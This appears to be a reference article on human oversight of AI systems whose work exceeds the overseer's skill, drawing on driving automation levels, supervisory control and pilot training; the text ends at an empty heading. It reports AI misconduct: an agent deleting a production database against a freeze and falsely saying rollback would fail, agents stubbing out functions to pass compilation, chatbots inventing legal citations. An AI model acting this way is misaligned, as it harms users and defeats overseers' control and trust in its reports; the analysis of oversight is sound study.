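# Human oversight of AI when the overseer cannot do the AI's task

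## What does driver assistance assume about the driver?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means having a person, the overseer, watch an AI system at work and step in when it goes wrong. Often the overseer could also do the work. For example, a radiologist who checks an AI tool's reading of a scan knows how to read scans. Many plans for keeping AI safe rely on the unstated assumption that the overseer can do the task, which becomes less reliable as AI systems move into work that their overseers never learned or cannot do as well as the AI.

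Engineers have developed the older arrangement, in which the overseer can do the job, most fully for cars. Many new cars can hold a lane and keep their distance from the car ahead while the driver watches. The vocabulary for such features comes from J3016, a document first issued in 2014 by SAE International, an association of engineers. The current edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). It defines terms and imposes no requirements. The manufacturer assigns a feature's level by stating what it designed the feature to do, and no outside test can determine the level. The wording may change, since the technically equivalent international text, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), has the status "to be revised".

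### The driving task and its fallback

J3016 is based on the *dynamic driving task*, the moment-to-moment work of driving. SAE International divides it into six parts: steering; accelerating and braking; watching the road, recognising what is there and preparing a response; carrying out that response; planning manoeuvres; and making the car noticeable with lights, horn and signals. The task does not include choosing a destination or route.

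The *fallback* is the response when the automation can no longer do its part of the driving, because something has broken or the car is leaving the conditions the feature was designed for. A person may continue driving. Otherwise, the person or the system brings the car to a *minimal risk condition*, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. A typical example is a car stopped on the hard shoulder with its hazard lights flashing. The broader term, also used outside driving, is a safe state.

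Levels 2, 3 and 4 differ in who does what:

| | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who steers, brakes and accelerates? | The system | The system | The system |
| Who watches the road and responds? | The driver, with limited help from the system | The system | The system |
| Who handles a failure? | The driver, at once | A ready user, usually after a request from the system | The system |

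The middle row matters most at Level 2. The feature controls steering and speed together but recognises only some of what happens on the road, so the driver has to recognise the rest. The driver is therefore already doing part of the task before anything goes wrong, and taking over means resuming all of it. For this reason, SAE International's definition of *supervise* includes not only watching but also responding to the feature's inappropriate actions and completing whatever part of the driving task the feature leaves undone.

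At Level 3, the user may stop watching the road but must stay able to respond, and the system keeps driving for at least several seconds after it asks for help. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee behind J3016, argued in an interview that it makes no sense to hand the driving to a person in a time-critical emergency, and that the vehicle has to get through the emergency before it passes control (SAE Mobility Media, *Amending the Automated-driving ‘Constitution’*, Autonomous Vehicle Engineering, 2021). Drivers at the lower levels get no such extra time. In one of J3016's examples, a Level 1 steering feature loses a camera and switches itself off as a message appears on the console, and the driver has to steer immediately.

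Level 4 drops the human fallback, which makes driverless taxis possible. Some Level 4 cars still let a person drive, but SAE International allows the system to delay giving up control. Its example is a high-speed convoy with small gaps between the vehicles, where the system can drive but a human may not be able to do so safely. The system may therefore steer the car out of the convoy before handing over control.

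### Where the driver's competence comes from

J3016 specifies almost nothing about how well a Level 2 driver has to drive. It defines a driver as anyone who performs part or all of the driving task or its fallback in real time, without mentioning skill or a licence. Only the Level 3 user has to be "properly qualified and able to operate the vehicle". The older edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2016), required only that the Level 3 user be able to operate the vehicle. These roles are also set by design, regardless of what people do in practice, so a Level 3 user who has fallen asleep at the wheel is still, by the standard's definitions, the fallback-ready user.

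The standard assumes that somebody in the driver's role will watch, correct and, whenever necessary, drive. The assumption that this person can drive comes from licensing law, which generally bars people without a licence from driving on public roads. SAE International deliberately keeps the two assumptions separate, describing its levels as technical rather than legal and warning that words such as "driver" may have a different meaning in law.

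The driver stays legally responsible even as the car does more. According to Vezess' *Érdekes döntést hozott az ENSZ, a magyar autósokat is érintheti* (2026), a Hungarian motoring report, United Nations rules agreed in January 2026 let Level 2 systems start some manoeuvres on their own, such as changing lanes or overtaking, while the driver answers for any crash or offence that follows. This gives the driver a strong reason to judge the manoeuvre well, but does not make them able to do so.

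A driving licence doesn't show that someone has all the skills Level 2 driver assistance requires. In a typical practical test, an examiner watches the candidate drive in ordinary traffic, and many countries also require a theory test on the rules of the road. A pass is good evidence that the candidate could perform the dynamic driving task on that day, in the conditions that came up. It is much weaker evidence that the same person can watch a machine drive for an hour and catch its one mistake, or can still drive well after years of letting the car do most of the driving. For prototypes, SAE International has thought that supervision calls for its own training. Its *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles* (2020) covers the training of the test drivers who sit in the car as its fallback.

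SAE International notes in J3016 that the driving task and its fallback are distinct functions, and that a capability for one does not guarantee a capability for the other. Its example is a Level 3 automated system, which can do the entire driving task within its limits but still needs a person when something breaks. FAME's *Dynamic driving task fallback* (2024), an entry in an EU-funded taxonomy, repeats the note with the same example.

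The wording isn't limited to machines, however, and the point seems to hold for people too. In ordinary driving, the driver has built up the situation over the previous minutes, whereas a driver who takes over as a fallback enters a situation that somebody or something else created, possibly in a damaged car. The *competent human fallback assumption*, the design assumption that the overseer can do the automated task well enough to take it over, treats these as the same task. That is somewhat reasonable for cars, because correcting a drift uses the same wheel, the same pedals and much the same habits as driving round a bend, so a licensed driver starts a long way ahead of somebody who has never driven. Other kinds of work may have no such overlap between the ordinary task and the fallback.

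### Five abilities in one drifting car

"Taking over" involves several abilities, and a person can have some without the others. A competent fallback has to notice a fault, judge it, stop the system, perform the task, and restore what the fault damaged. This breakdown is this reference's own and does not appear in J3016.

One of SAE International's examples can illustrate all five. A car is in stop-and-go traffic with a Level 2 feature on. A brake caliper, the clamp that presses the brake pads against the disc, is malfunctioning, so the car pulls slightly to the left, out of its lane, whenever it brakes.

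The driver notices a problem by seeing the lane marking slide towards the wrong part of the windscreen or feeling the steering tug. At this level of assistance, the driver's job includes looking for trouble without waiting for an alert.

The driver must be able to judge whether the car is drifting or steering around something, how close the traffic in the next lane is, and whether the problem will happen again the next time the brakes are touched. The last judgment separates two cases that look alike for the first second. A feature that briefly loses a worn lane marking has reached a limit of its design, which is not a system failure under J3016, and a nudge of the wheel may be enough to correct it. A bad brake caliper is a malfunction, and the problem will persist.

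The driver can stop the feature by switching it off, and a Level 2 system must then release control immediately. Switching it off does not by itself make the car safe, because the car is still moving, now with nobody steering it. For a moment, it is arguably in a worse position than before.

Taking over requires most of what people ordinarily call driving skill. The driver steers back into the lane, allows for the car's pull when braking, watches other road users and pulls onto the shoulder if the car is no longer fit to drive. SAE International also lets the driver correct the car's position without switching the feature off, so stopping the feature and taking over need not happen in a fixed order.

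**Restore.** Steering back into the lane corrects the drift, but it doesn't repair the brake caliper, or the door of the next car if the two have touched. Garages, insurers and hospitals deal with damage and injuries, and the driver only needs to know whom to call. The fallback in J3016 ends before any repairs or treatment, once a driver is back in control or the car has safely stopped.

The standard also gives the example of the broken caliper for a Level 4 car. The system recognises the deviation, corrects the car's position and keeps driving in its damaged state until it reaches a minimal risk condition. The system now has all of the first four abilities, and people are needed only for the repair.

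### From drivers to overseers of AI

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight of AI in general as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. Under this definition, which grew out of a 2025 research seminar, one or more people monitor the system's operation and output and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or legal provisions call for it. Oversight is successful, by this definition, to the extent that it makes harms less likely or less severe.

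This definition does not require the overseer to be able to do the task. Gaube and colleagues list correcting an output as only one possible intervention, alongside halting a process, flagging a case, escalating a decision, and retraining or redesigning the system. They also let several people share the job. In their worked example, an AI tool checks head CT scans for bleeding, radiologists review what it flags, a senior radiologist audits decisions, and a clinical safety officer watches for a gradual decline in the tool's performance. A Level 2 driver must have the first four abilities alone and use them within seconds, whereas a hospital can spread them across a department.

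Gaube and colleagues then set out three aims for effective oversight, each more demanding than the one before:

- **Handover**: people take over when the system fails or reaches the edge of its competence. They need enough awareness of the situation for the transfer to be safe.
- **Error detection**: people identify inadequate behaviour and decide whether to override it. Success depends on how detectable the errors are, on the overseer's ability to spot them, and on whether the available interventions work.
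- **Synergy**: people step in on the wrong outputs and leave the right ones alone, to the point where human and AI together perform better than either would separately.

Level 3 driving is almost purely a handover task, since the system usually announces that it needs help. Level 2 combines handover with error detection, because the driver has to find the fault as well as deal with it. Vezess cites the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, as finding no clear evidence that partial automation by itself reduces crashes. This is a discouraging result for synergy, given that the driver can normally do the whole job.

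The order of the three aims assumes an overseer who can do the task. For one who cannot, handover goes from the easiest aim to an impossible one, though they may still detect some errors, depending on the work. Someone who has never driven, sitting behind the wheel of the drifting car, will probably *notice* the drift, since anyone can see a car cross a white line, and may *judge* correctly that something is wrong. They can *stop* the feature by pressing a button, and can call a garage afterwards, but they cannot *take over*, so stopping the feature leaves them in charge of a moving car that they cannot drive.

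A hospital administrator overseeing the tool in the radiologist's place would notice if it crashed or returned a blank report. But if it missed a small bleed, the report would look like any other, and the administrator could not notice the error, judge it or take over the reading. The administrator would still have the authority to switch the tool off but no good way to tell when to use it. Gaube and colleagues warn that such arrangements give people responsibility without the means to prevent harm, and so create an illusion of control. If a radiologist is available, they can still read the scan after the tool is stopped, because stopping it leaves the scan intact, and restoring is also possible if they can recall the patient in time.

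## In what ways can an AI's work be beyond its overseer?

The hospital administrator cannot take over from the AI tool because they never learned to read scans. A radiologist who let the tool read almost every scan for ten years could lose the skill and become nearly as helpless. There are also tasks that nobody the hospital could call can do, or can do in time. These three skill gaps look much the same when the tool fails, since no one present can do the work, but they need different remedies.

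If the overseer never learned the task, the natural remedy is to bring in someone who did. The overseer could also be trained, but in medicine or law that takes years. An expert on call helps only if the overseer can tell when to call, can afford the expert's fee, and gets an answer in time to prevent harm.

An overseer who has lost a skill needs practice, which a hospital could provide by giving its radiologist a share of the scans to read unaided. Relearning is usually quicker than learning from nothing. Noticing the loss may be harder, because the radiologist's diploma and job title stay the same, and a hospital that believes it already has an expert has no reason to call another.

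Neither remedy helps with a task that no available person can do. In SAE International's example of a high-speed convoy, more training might not help any human driver, so the system leaves the convoy before handing over control. Other substitutes for human skill include moving to a safe state and using a check that a computer can run. Research mathematics may supply purer examples of such tasks, perhaps in some of the manuscripts OpenAI published in October 2026, which were written by an unreleased model. Whether a capable person is available can also depend on the setting. Getting help with a difficult scan may only require a phone call in a teaching hospital, but on a ship without a radio link there is nobody to ask.

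An AI can also produce more work than its overseer has time to check, even if the overseer could check any single item. Adding competent overseers, slowing the AI down, or checking a well-chosen sample would help, but improving the one overseer's skill would help only a little.

### A database that wasn't lost

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor and founder of the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, was building a web app on Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs code from instructions in ordinary language. Lemkin is not a professional programmer. He had worked with the agent for nine days when it deleted the app's live production database of executive contacts, according to an article quoted in the Spanish blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. The database held thousands of entries, according to Tom's Hardware. Lemkin had told the agent not to change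 any code without permission, according to the AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), which preserves a report from The Register.

The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier saved state, would not work (Fortune, 2025). Lemkin repeated this in his posts, which LatestLY reproduced, and soon afterwards posted that the rollback had worked. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback that also reverses changes to the database. Accounts differ on who recovered the data. Fortune credits Lemkin, while the article in the Spanish post credits Replit. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that the company had backups, according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*.

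Lemkin needed no programming skill to *notice* that his data had gone, or to *judge* that deleting it was wrong, because he had forbidden changes. He could not judge the agent's claim that the loss was permanent, and he seems to have believed it for a while. He had tried to *stop* the agent in advance by declaring a freeze on changes, but this was only an instruction, and the agent still had the access it needed to delete the data. He probably could not have *taken over* and written the app by hand. He could *restore* the data, or at least ask for it to be restored, because the platform had a feature for that, but he did not know this at the critical moment.

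Lemkin could easily have found someone to tell him to try the rollback, such as any professional developer or Replit's own staff. But an expert would have been more useful before the deletion. Lemkin recalled in his posts that a chief technology officer had once taught him never to touch the production database, but he apparently did not know how to enforce that rule. A working engineer would normally do it with a permission setting that prevents the agent from reaching the live data. Fortune reported that Masad afterwards announced an automatic separation between development and production databases, a better rollback, and a mode in which the agent only plans. These changes build some of an engineer's precautions into the product, so they also protect customers who would not know to ask for them.

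### Briefs that cite cases nobody decided

People who go to court without a lawyer are in a similar position, usually with less help available. A chatbot can write them a brief that looks professional, but some of these briefs cite cases that do not exist. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, maintains a public database of decisions in which, with a few exceptions, the court found or implied that a party had relied on content invented by AI. He had identified 1,522 by the end of May 2026. By 10 October the figure was 2,184, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, an increase of about five a day.

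Vaquill also broke down the 1,492 American entries. Litigants without lawyers account for 885 of them (59 percent) and lawyers for 587 (39 percent). By comparison, self-represented people brought 16.8 percent of federal civil cases in fiscal 2025, excluding prisoners, according to a working paper by Anand Shah and Joshua Levy that Thubron described in *People without lawyers are using AI to flood courts with lawsuits*. People without legal training therefore seem to get caught far more often than their share of cases would suggest. The comparison is rough, because Charlotin's database also covers state courts, where more people represent themselves. Vaquill also notes that nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings went unchallenged, so neither group's error rate can be calculated.

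Some faults in these briefs take more legal knowledge to find than others. Checking that a case exists takes almost none. Charlotin told AFP, in The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), that no lawyer knows all past cases, so even a lawyer has to look a citation up. In a Missouri property dispute, an appellant admitted at the hearing that she had drafted parts of her brief with AI. The judges found that four of its six cases were fictitious, which six searches would probably have revealed. The court dismissed the appeal, which also had many procedural defects, and ordered her to pay $10,000 in damages, according to Legal Newsline's *Court orders appellant to pay $10K for frivolous filing*.

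A search won't catch some other errors. In September 2026 a federal judge in Colorado ruled on objections from a member of the armed forces who was contesting tax collection over a restaurant he had owned. The judge inferred from the citations that he had used AI. Some citations gave the wrong court. Others identified a real case correctly but misdescribed it, in one instance stating the opposite of its actual outcome, as Greenberg Traurig's *When The Robot Lies* (2026) recounts. Someone has to read and understand the opinion to catch a misdescription like this.

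Deciding whether an argument is worth making takes even more knowledge. A Florida appeal in July 2026 raised fifteen issues. The judges called them "either unpreserved, inadequately briefed, or wholly meritless" in a decision reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Considering Whether Litigant Should Be Barred from Further Self-Represented Filings* (2026). An issue is unpreserved if the party failed to raise it properly in the lower court, and checking every citation in the brief would not reveal that.

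So a self-represented litigant can, with some effort, notice the crudest errors but can judge few of the others. Stopping is easier than it was for Lemkin, since a brief has no effect until somebody files it. Taking over is possible only in a weak sense, since the litigant may do the task badly with or without the AI. Thubron describes a Minnesota man whose handwritten complaint a court dismissed within a month for lack of jurisdiction. Three months later he returned with a typed complaint and 50 further filings, produced with the help of ChatGPT and Claude, and the court dismissed that case too. Restoring is only partly possible, since a litigant can withdraw a false citation but may not be able to recover a lost appeal or the damages.

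In each of these cases a lawyer was competent to do the task, and the obstacle to using one is often, but not always, the price. Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* reports that an insurer has sued OpenAI, alleging that its tool convinced a woman to dismiss her lawyer and reopen a disability settlement. If the allegation is true, she already had an expert and gave up that help on the AI's advice.

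The 587 entries for lawyers are a reason not to expect too much from expertise. AFP reports that a Louisiana lawyer's clerk found fabricated quotations in a draft that Claude had written. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it. The judge found seven quotations that were invented or misrepresented, and fined him $1,000. The lawyer was trained to make every check that the self-represented litigants could not, so he needed to take the time to review the filing rather than call in an expert.

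Professionals can also run into a true skill gap when an AI system carries them into a neighbouring field. *Capability-Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human–LLM Collaboration* (Yang and Ma, 2026) calls this "professional domain drift". For example, an economist reading an AI's account of a clinical trial may find it familiar enough to feel competent. Yang and Ma argue that the usual prompts to slow down and think assume that people can tell when they are out of their depth. They propose giving the AI a profile of the user's strong, mixed and weak fields, so that it adds more warnings where the user is weak.

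In the pilot, when the profile described a language-technology specialist, the AI stepped in on 1 of 30 computing questions and on all 30 medical and legal ones. When the profile described a literature scholar, it stepped in on all 30 computing questions. The models evidently follow the profile. No human users took part, so the pilot doesn't show whether the warnings would lead anyone to catch an error or call an expert.

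### A million lines and one engineer

Jarred Sumner wrote Bun, a widely used set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs, in a programming language called Zig. By 2026 it had grown to 535,496 lines. That May he used AI agents to translate all of it into Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had made Bun crash. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that the job would have taken three engineers a year. It took 11 days, with one engineer in charge and up to 64 copies of Anthropic's model Claude working at once. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has an interest in the project appearing successful.

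The translation added 1,009,272 lines, more than Sumner could read in the 11 days. He would have had to read more than one line a second, day and night. But he had written the first version of Bun himself, and nothing in his account suggests that he would have been unable to understand a typical page of the new code.

Sumner spent much of his effort on the process that produced the code. He started with a trial on 3 of the 1,448 files. For each file, one agent wrote the code and two others looked for faults, seeing only the changes and not the writer's reasoning. Bun's more than 60,000 existing tests then ran against the new version. Sumner compared samples of the old and new code side by side and checked that the tests were really running. When he asked for code that would compile, the agents replaced troublesome functions with empty stand-ins. He added a rule for the reviewers, and the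 problem stopped within a few hours. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the first full draft took about two days and none of it compiled, so most of the 11 days were spent making it work.

Sumner lists 19 known regressions, things that worked before the translation and failed after it, and says the team has fixed them all. One came from a safety check that contained an instruction to register a file for live reloading. In Zig, such a check runs in every version of the program, but the Rust equivalent, including any instruction inside it, is left out of the version users receive. Live reloading therefore worked in test builds but broke for some users. A competent engineer could understand and repair the fault once somebody had found it.

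Sumner had all five abilities for any one piece of the code, but he could notice faults in the whole only through tests, AI reviewers and samples. He could not have finished the translation by hand in anything like the same time, but he did not need to, because the Zig version still worked and he could have kept it. He could also have called on competent people from Bun's team, and each additional engineer could have read some more of the code, whereas a second investor would have added little to Lemkin's oversight. Sumner's method depended on the tests, and few kinds of work come with anything similar; there is no test suite for a legal brief, for example.

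Courts face the volume problem without that help. A judge can check any brief a self-represented litigant files, but somebody has to read every one, which leaves judges short of time. Shah and Levy found, in Thubron's summary, that by 2025 these litigants' cases were generating 158 percent more docket entries per court in their first 180 days than before AI. Of the 2026 complaints in their sample, more than 18 percent probably contained AI-generated text.

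Volume can also create a skill gap later. If AI agents write a million lines of code, the engineers may end up responsible for a program that none of them has studied. Sumner tried to prevent this by having the agents translate almost line for line, so that anyone who knew the Zig code would recognise the Rust. But most of the 19 regressions came from code that looks the same in both languages and behaves differently, so knowing the old version could mislead an engineer.

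## Is supervising automation a different skill from doing the task?

While his agents translated Bun, Sumner did work that nobody translating it by hand would have needed to do, such as writing a rule for the AI reviewers. Engineers call this kind of work *supervisory control*. If it is a separate skill, people might be able to learn it without first learning the task, and an overseer who cannot do an AI's work might still oversee it well.

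### The five functions of a supervisor

The idea came out of space flight. Signals between the ground and a distant spacecraft can take minutes or hours, so nobody on the ground can steer the craft moment by moment. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) recounts that Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, suggested dividing control between computers on board and people on the ground. So the supervisor in the original case could not take over either, though because of the delay rather than a lack of skill.

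Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, compare the supervisor to a manager, who gives staff general directions and receives summaries of the results. They list five functions: plan, teach (they say "instruct"), monitor, intervene and learn. In a car with Level 2 driver assistance, the functions might look like this:

| Function | What the supervisor does | In the car | Driving skill needed |
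|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Decides what the computer should control, and when to shut it down | Decides whether to use the feature on a wet mountain road | Knowing which roads are difficult |
| Teach | Gives the computer its instructions | Sets the speed and the following distance | Very little |
| Monitor | Watches whether the system works properly and makes small adjustments | Watches the road and the car's place in the lane | Knowing what good driving looks like |
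| Intervene | Breaks into the automatic control to stop a task, start another or act by hand | Switches the feature off, or steers | Very little to switch it off, all of it to drive on |
| Learn | Uses experience to plan better | Remembers that the feature loses worn lane markings | Telling a mistake from a sensible surprise |

Intervening is the only function that can require the whole skill of driving, and only when the driver has to continue by hand. Teaching mostly requires knowledge of the machine. Planning, monitoring and learning require knowledge of driving, which isn't quite the same as being able to drive. Someone who has never had a licence may know, after years as a passenger, that a car is too close to the lorry in front.

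Hawley and colleagues, writing for the US Army about the Patriot air defence missile system, make a similar distinction using a scheme by the Danish researcher Jens Rasmussen. Rasmussen separated practised movements that need no conscious thought, actions that follow a known rule, and problem-solving where no rule applies. Hawley and colleagues write that automation takes over most of the movements and many of the rules, and leaves the problem-solving to people. This was a fair description in 2005, but AI agents that write and debug programs now do some of the problem-solving too. The supervisor may then have to judge solutions they could not have found.

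A supervisor's job involves more than the five abilities of a competent fallback. Noticing, judging, stopping and taking over are part of monitoring and intervening, but a supervisor also plans and teaches before anything has gone wrong. Lemkin, for example, made his most serious mistake at this earlier stage, when he left the agent with access to the live database.

Planning well also depends on knowing how far to trust the machine. Sheridan and Hennessy write that an operator who trusts a system too little wastes time checking it, and beyond some point would rather do the job alone. As an example of too much trust, they cite a 1982 finding that fairly inexperienced operators may hand a task to a computer even when readily available evidence shows that they could do it better and faster themselves. These operators were skilled enough to do the task but still made a poor decision as supervisors.

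*Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (Sheridan, 1984) lists six functions, one more than the five Sheridan counts elsewhere. The additional function, between monitoring and intervening, is discovering when the automation has failed or finished. The hospital administrator who oversees the scan-reading tool would fall short at this function.

### What airlines had to teach their pilots

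Airline pilots had to become supervisors as cockpits became more automated in the 1970s and 1980s. They already knew how to fly, but the new systems often puzzled them. Pilots commonly asked "What's it doing now?", and misunderstandings about what the automation would do next contributed to fatal crashes.

Some pilots also came to rely on warning systems that engineers had intended as a backup. In 1988 a crew chatted before take-off and forgot to set the wing flaps. The system that should have warned them wasn't working, and the plane crashed moments after leaving the ground, killing 14 people. Setting the flaps is routine for an airline pilot, so the crew knew how to do the task they missed.

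The industry first responded with longer manuals. The manual for one version of the Boeing 727 had 342 pages in 1970, and a typical manual for the Boeing 757 had 1,500 in 1983. Since few people could remember that much, airlines turned to researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Some researchers learned to fly, and some pilots took research degrees.

Airlines eventually taught pilots three kinds of knowledge. The first was a simple working picture of what the automation does and will do next. The second was about the pilots' own minds, including how attention drifts when a machine is doing the work and how people react to surprises and repeated false alarms. The third was about how the job of flying had changed, and pilots learned to see themselves as members of a team in which any person or machine could be wrong, while remaining in charge of the flight.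 Pilots inclined to trust the automation over their own judgment got "turn-it-off training".

In two-pilot cockpits, the industry also changed the title of the pilot who isn't handling the controls from "pilot not flying" to "pilot monitoring". The new title makes monitoring a duty in its own right, and airlines teach techniques for doing it well. But the pilot monitoring is also a qualified pilot, who may be at the controls on the next flight, so we can learn little from the change about monitors who cannot fly.

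The claim that this training made flying safer rests on timing. Advanced autopilots arrived in 1983 and had reached about half of the airline fleet by 1996, but the American crash rate was no lower in 1996 than in 1983. It settled at its present low level in the late 1990s and early 2000s, as airlines were adding the research on people and automation to their training. The automated cockpit changed little in that period and the supply of pilots did not change suddenly, which makes both less likely as explanations.

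But there was no comparison group of similar pilots without the training, and other improvements, such as better maintenance or weather forecasting, could have contributed. The courses also taught crews to work together and to handle errors of every kind. So even if the training did reduce crashes, it is hard to say how much of the benefit came from learning to supervise machines.

### Training people who can already drive

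Companies that test driverless cars on public roads often put a test driver behind the wheel solely to keep the car safe. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's *AVSC Best Practice for In-Vehicle Fallback Test Driver Selection, Training, and Oversight* (2019) is voluntary guidance on choosing and training these drivers for Level 4 and Level 5 cars. Candidates need a licence, at least three years' experience, and no serious traffic violations in the previous three years. They must also pass a driving assessment and be interested in new technology without being naively confident that it works.

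The training then starts with ordinary driving on a closed course, including evasive manoeuvres. Candidates must pass a test on this before they learn about the automation. They then study, for example, the strengths and weaknesses of each sensor, so that they know how far to trust the car as conditions change. In fault-injection training, instructors deliberately put the car into situations it cannot handle, and the candidate has to intervene. Other exercises teach candidates to notice when their attention has wandered. Once qualified, drivers should take a 15-minute break every two hours as a baseline, and companies should re-test their knowledge of the automation and their basic driving.

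This programme covers much the same material as the airlines' three kinds of knowledge. It treats supervising as something a good driver still has to learn, but in addition to driving skill rather than in place of it. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium reports no comparison of test drivers with and without the training, so the guidance is evidence of what developers believe, not of what works. The guidance also doesn't cover Level 2 or Level 3 cars, whose drivers are ordinary members of the public.

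A British experiment compared two kinds of training for ordinary drivers. According to the RAC Foundation's *More not less driver training needed for semi-automated cars* (2020), University of Nottingham researchers gave experienced drivers 15 minutes to train themselves before driving a simulated Level 3 car. One group read a document based on the user manual of a car with Level 2 features. The other watched a narrated slide presentation that taught a routine called CHAT ("check, assess, takeover"), which resembles the "mirror, signal, manoeuvre" that British learners memorise.

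While the car drove itself, participants could look at a phone, read or do nothing. When it asked them to take over, the two groups behaved very differently:

| | CHAT training | Manual only |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed a car following too closely during the handover | 90% | 24% |
| Average time before first glance at the road | 7.3 seconds | 21 seconds |
| Average time during which they kept glancing at the other activity | 1.8 seconds | 11.2 seconds |

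The CHAT group also checked their mirrors more often, even while the car was driving itself, and prepared for longer before changing lanes. Three-quarters of the people who had only read the manual missed a hazard that drivers normally look for in the mirror. Both groups were experienced drivers, so differences in driving skill are unlikely to explain the results.

The experiment had several limits, however. The researchers acknowledge that the training probably motivated people to behave in a particular way, and some of the measures, such as mirror checks, are close to what the training had told them to do. One group had a narrated presentation and the other a written document, so the format may have mattered as well as the content. The handovers were also planned, and the car announced each one, so the experiment tested how people prepare to take over, not whether they would catch an error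 the car had failed to detect.

It is also uncertain whether drivers would take such training outside a laboratory. Most drivers learn about partial automation by trial and error, according to the AAA Foundation's *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems* (2025). In its study, people drove a Ford electric car along a 107-mile route, using its partial automation. The car contained training materials, but nobody told the participants to use them. Half could watch a video while parked, the other half could play short interactive lessons at set points on the road, and everyone had a flip-book on the passenger seat.

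More than 80 percent of the people offered the interactive lessons completed most or all of them, and participants were significantly more likely to report using these than the video or the flip-book. The researchers had chosen a route with light traffic and placed the lessons on stretches they considered safe, which would be harder to do on ordinary journeys. The AAA Foundation did not measure whether the lessons made anyone a better supervisor. It can't be assumed that they did, because studies of high-school driver education in the United States found that teenagers who took the courses crashed about as often as those who didn't.

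How much a supervisor has to learn probably depends on the work. Fifteen minutes of training made a large difference in the Nottingham simulator, whereas Hawley and colleagues propose training air defence crews throughout their careers. Crews would train first to monitor and intervene, then to learn from experience and teach the system, and finally to plan, with periods on the job between stages.

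### Overseers who are not experts in the task

All these trainees could already fly or drive, so their results cannot show whether someone who cannot do the task could supervise it well. Research on AI oversight allows for such a person. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes *domain experts*, who can judge an output because they know the field, from *oversight experts*, who are trained to detect AI failures.

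*Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example in which an oversight expert works with domain experts. One person monitors the technical functioning of an AI system across many cases, while medical professionals evaluate the individual outputs that require their knowledge. The first person might notice that the tool had suddenly begun to flag twice as many scans, without being able to read any of them, but only a medical professional could tell whether a particular scan showed a bleed. This arrangement seems sensible, but because it includes domain experts, it does not show that an oversight expert can manage alone.

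Both papers also use four conditions for effective oversight from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues. An overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge, control over their own actions (which fatigue can take away), and the right intentions. The ability to do the task is not on the list, though it could count as part of knowledge, depending on what the overseer has to know. Ditz and colleagues describe the knowledge condition as knowing enough about the AI system and understanding the consequences of intervening. That may be enough to catch some faults, but not a missed bleed.

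Domain experts can find oversight difficult too. Faas and colleagues asked four groups of people with backgrounds in psychology or computer science to oversee an AI system that graded student tests. They had 20 minutes to check 82 graded answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every test, in effect redoing the grading, and found this ineffective and frustrating.

Participants felt better about more selective approaches, such as learning where the AI was weak and then looking there for points it should not have awarded. These approaches resemble Sheridan's planning and learning more than they resemble grading. The workshops explored people's experiences and needs, and had no comparison group of oversight experts. They suggest that knowing a subject does not automatically give someone a good method for overseeing work in it, but they do not show that such a method works without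 the knowledge.

Early experiments offer a little evidence that non-experts can supervise automation. Sheridan reports preliminary work in which people watched a "black box" system fail and inferred rules for its behaviour. The rules were imprecise but predicted the system's responses well. So it seems possible to learn when a machine is likely to go wrong without knowing how it does its job. However, the participants could see the failures. The administrator cannot see a missed bleed, and so would have nothing to learn from unless a radiologist pointed out the errors.

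Others think that supervisors need to know the task well. Hawley and colleagues argue that anyone monitoring an automated system has to know what correct behaviour is, which takes "a high level of system expertise". They recommend teaching operators to do the job by hand before they use the automation, so that they have a basis for judging it. They also repeat a question from Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial operators, about whether an unskilled person can monitor a complex system at all. Their paper reviews earlier research and doesn't test these claims, but it draws on the record of the Patriot missile system. In both Gulf wars, Patriot shot down Iraqi ballistic missiles in a fully automatic mode while its operators watched. It also fired on friendly forces an unacceptable number of times because it misclassified what it had detected.

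Management research offers similar evidence. The leadership researcher Amanda Goodall has found in several fields that organisations tend to do better when their leader knows the core work. In a 2011 study of leading American hospitals, she found that those run by doctors had higher quality scores than those run by professional managers. The finding seems relevant because Sheridan modelled the supervisor of a machine on the supervisor of a team. But it is a correlation, and the best hospitals may be better at attracting doctors who can lead. Hospital chief executives also spend little time checking individual diagnoses. Much of the benefit could come from hiring good doctors or earning their respect, and neither has an obvious counterpart in overseeing an AI.

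An organisation may not have to choose between the two kinds of expert. In an air traffic control example, Gaube and colleagues suggest giving experienced controllers technical training, so that the same people know both the work and the AI. The controllers would test the system continually, look for errors that several of them had met, and decide when to use it, while developers and data scientists analysed the logs. This plan is reasonable where experienced controllers exist.

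### What a clean test would look like

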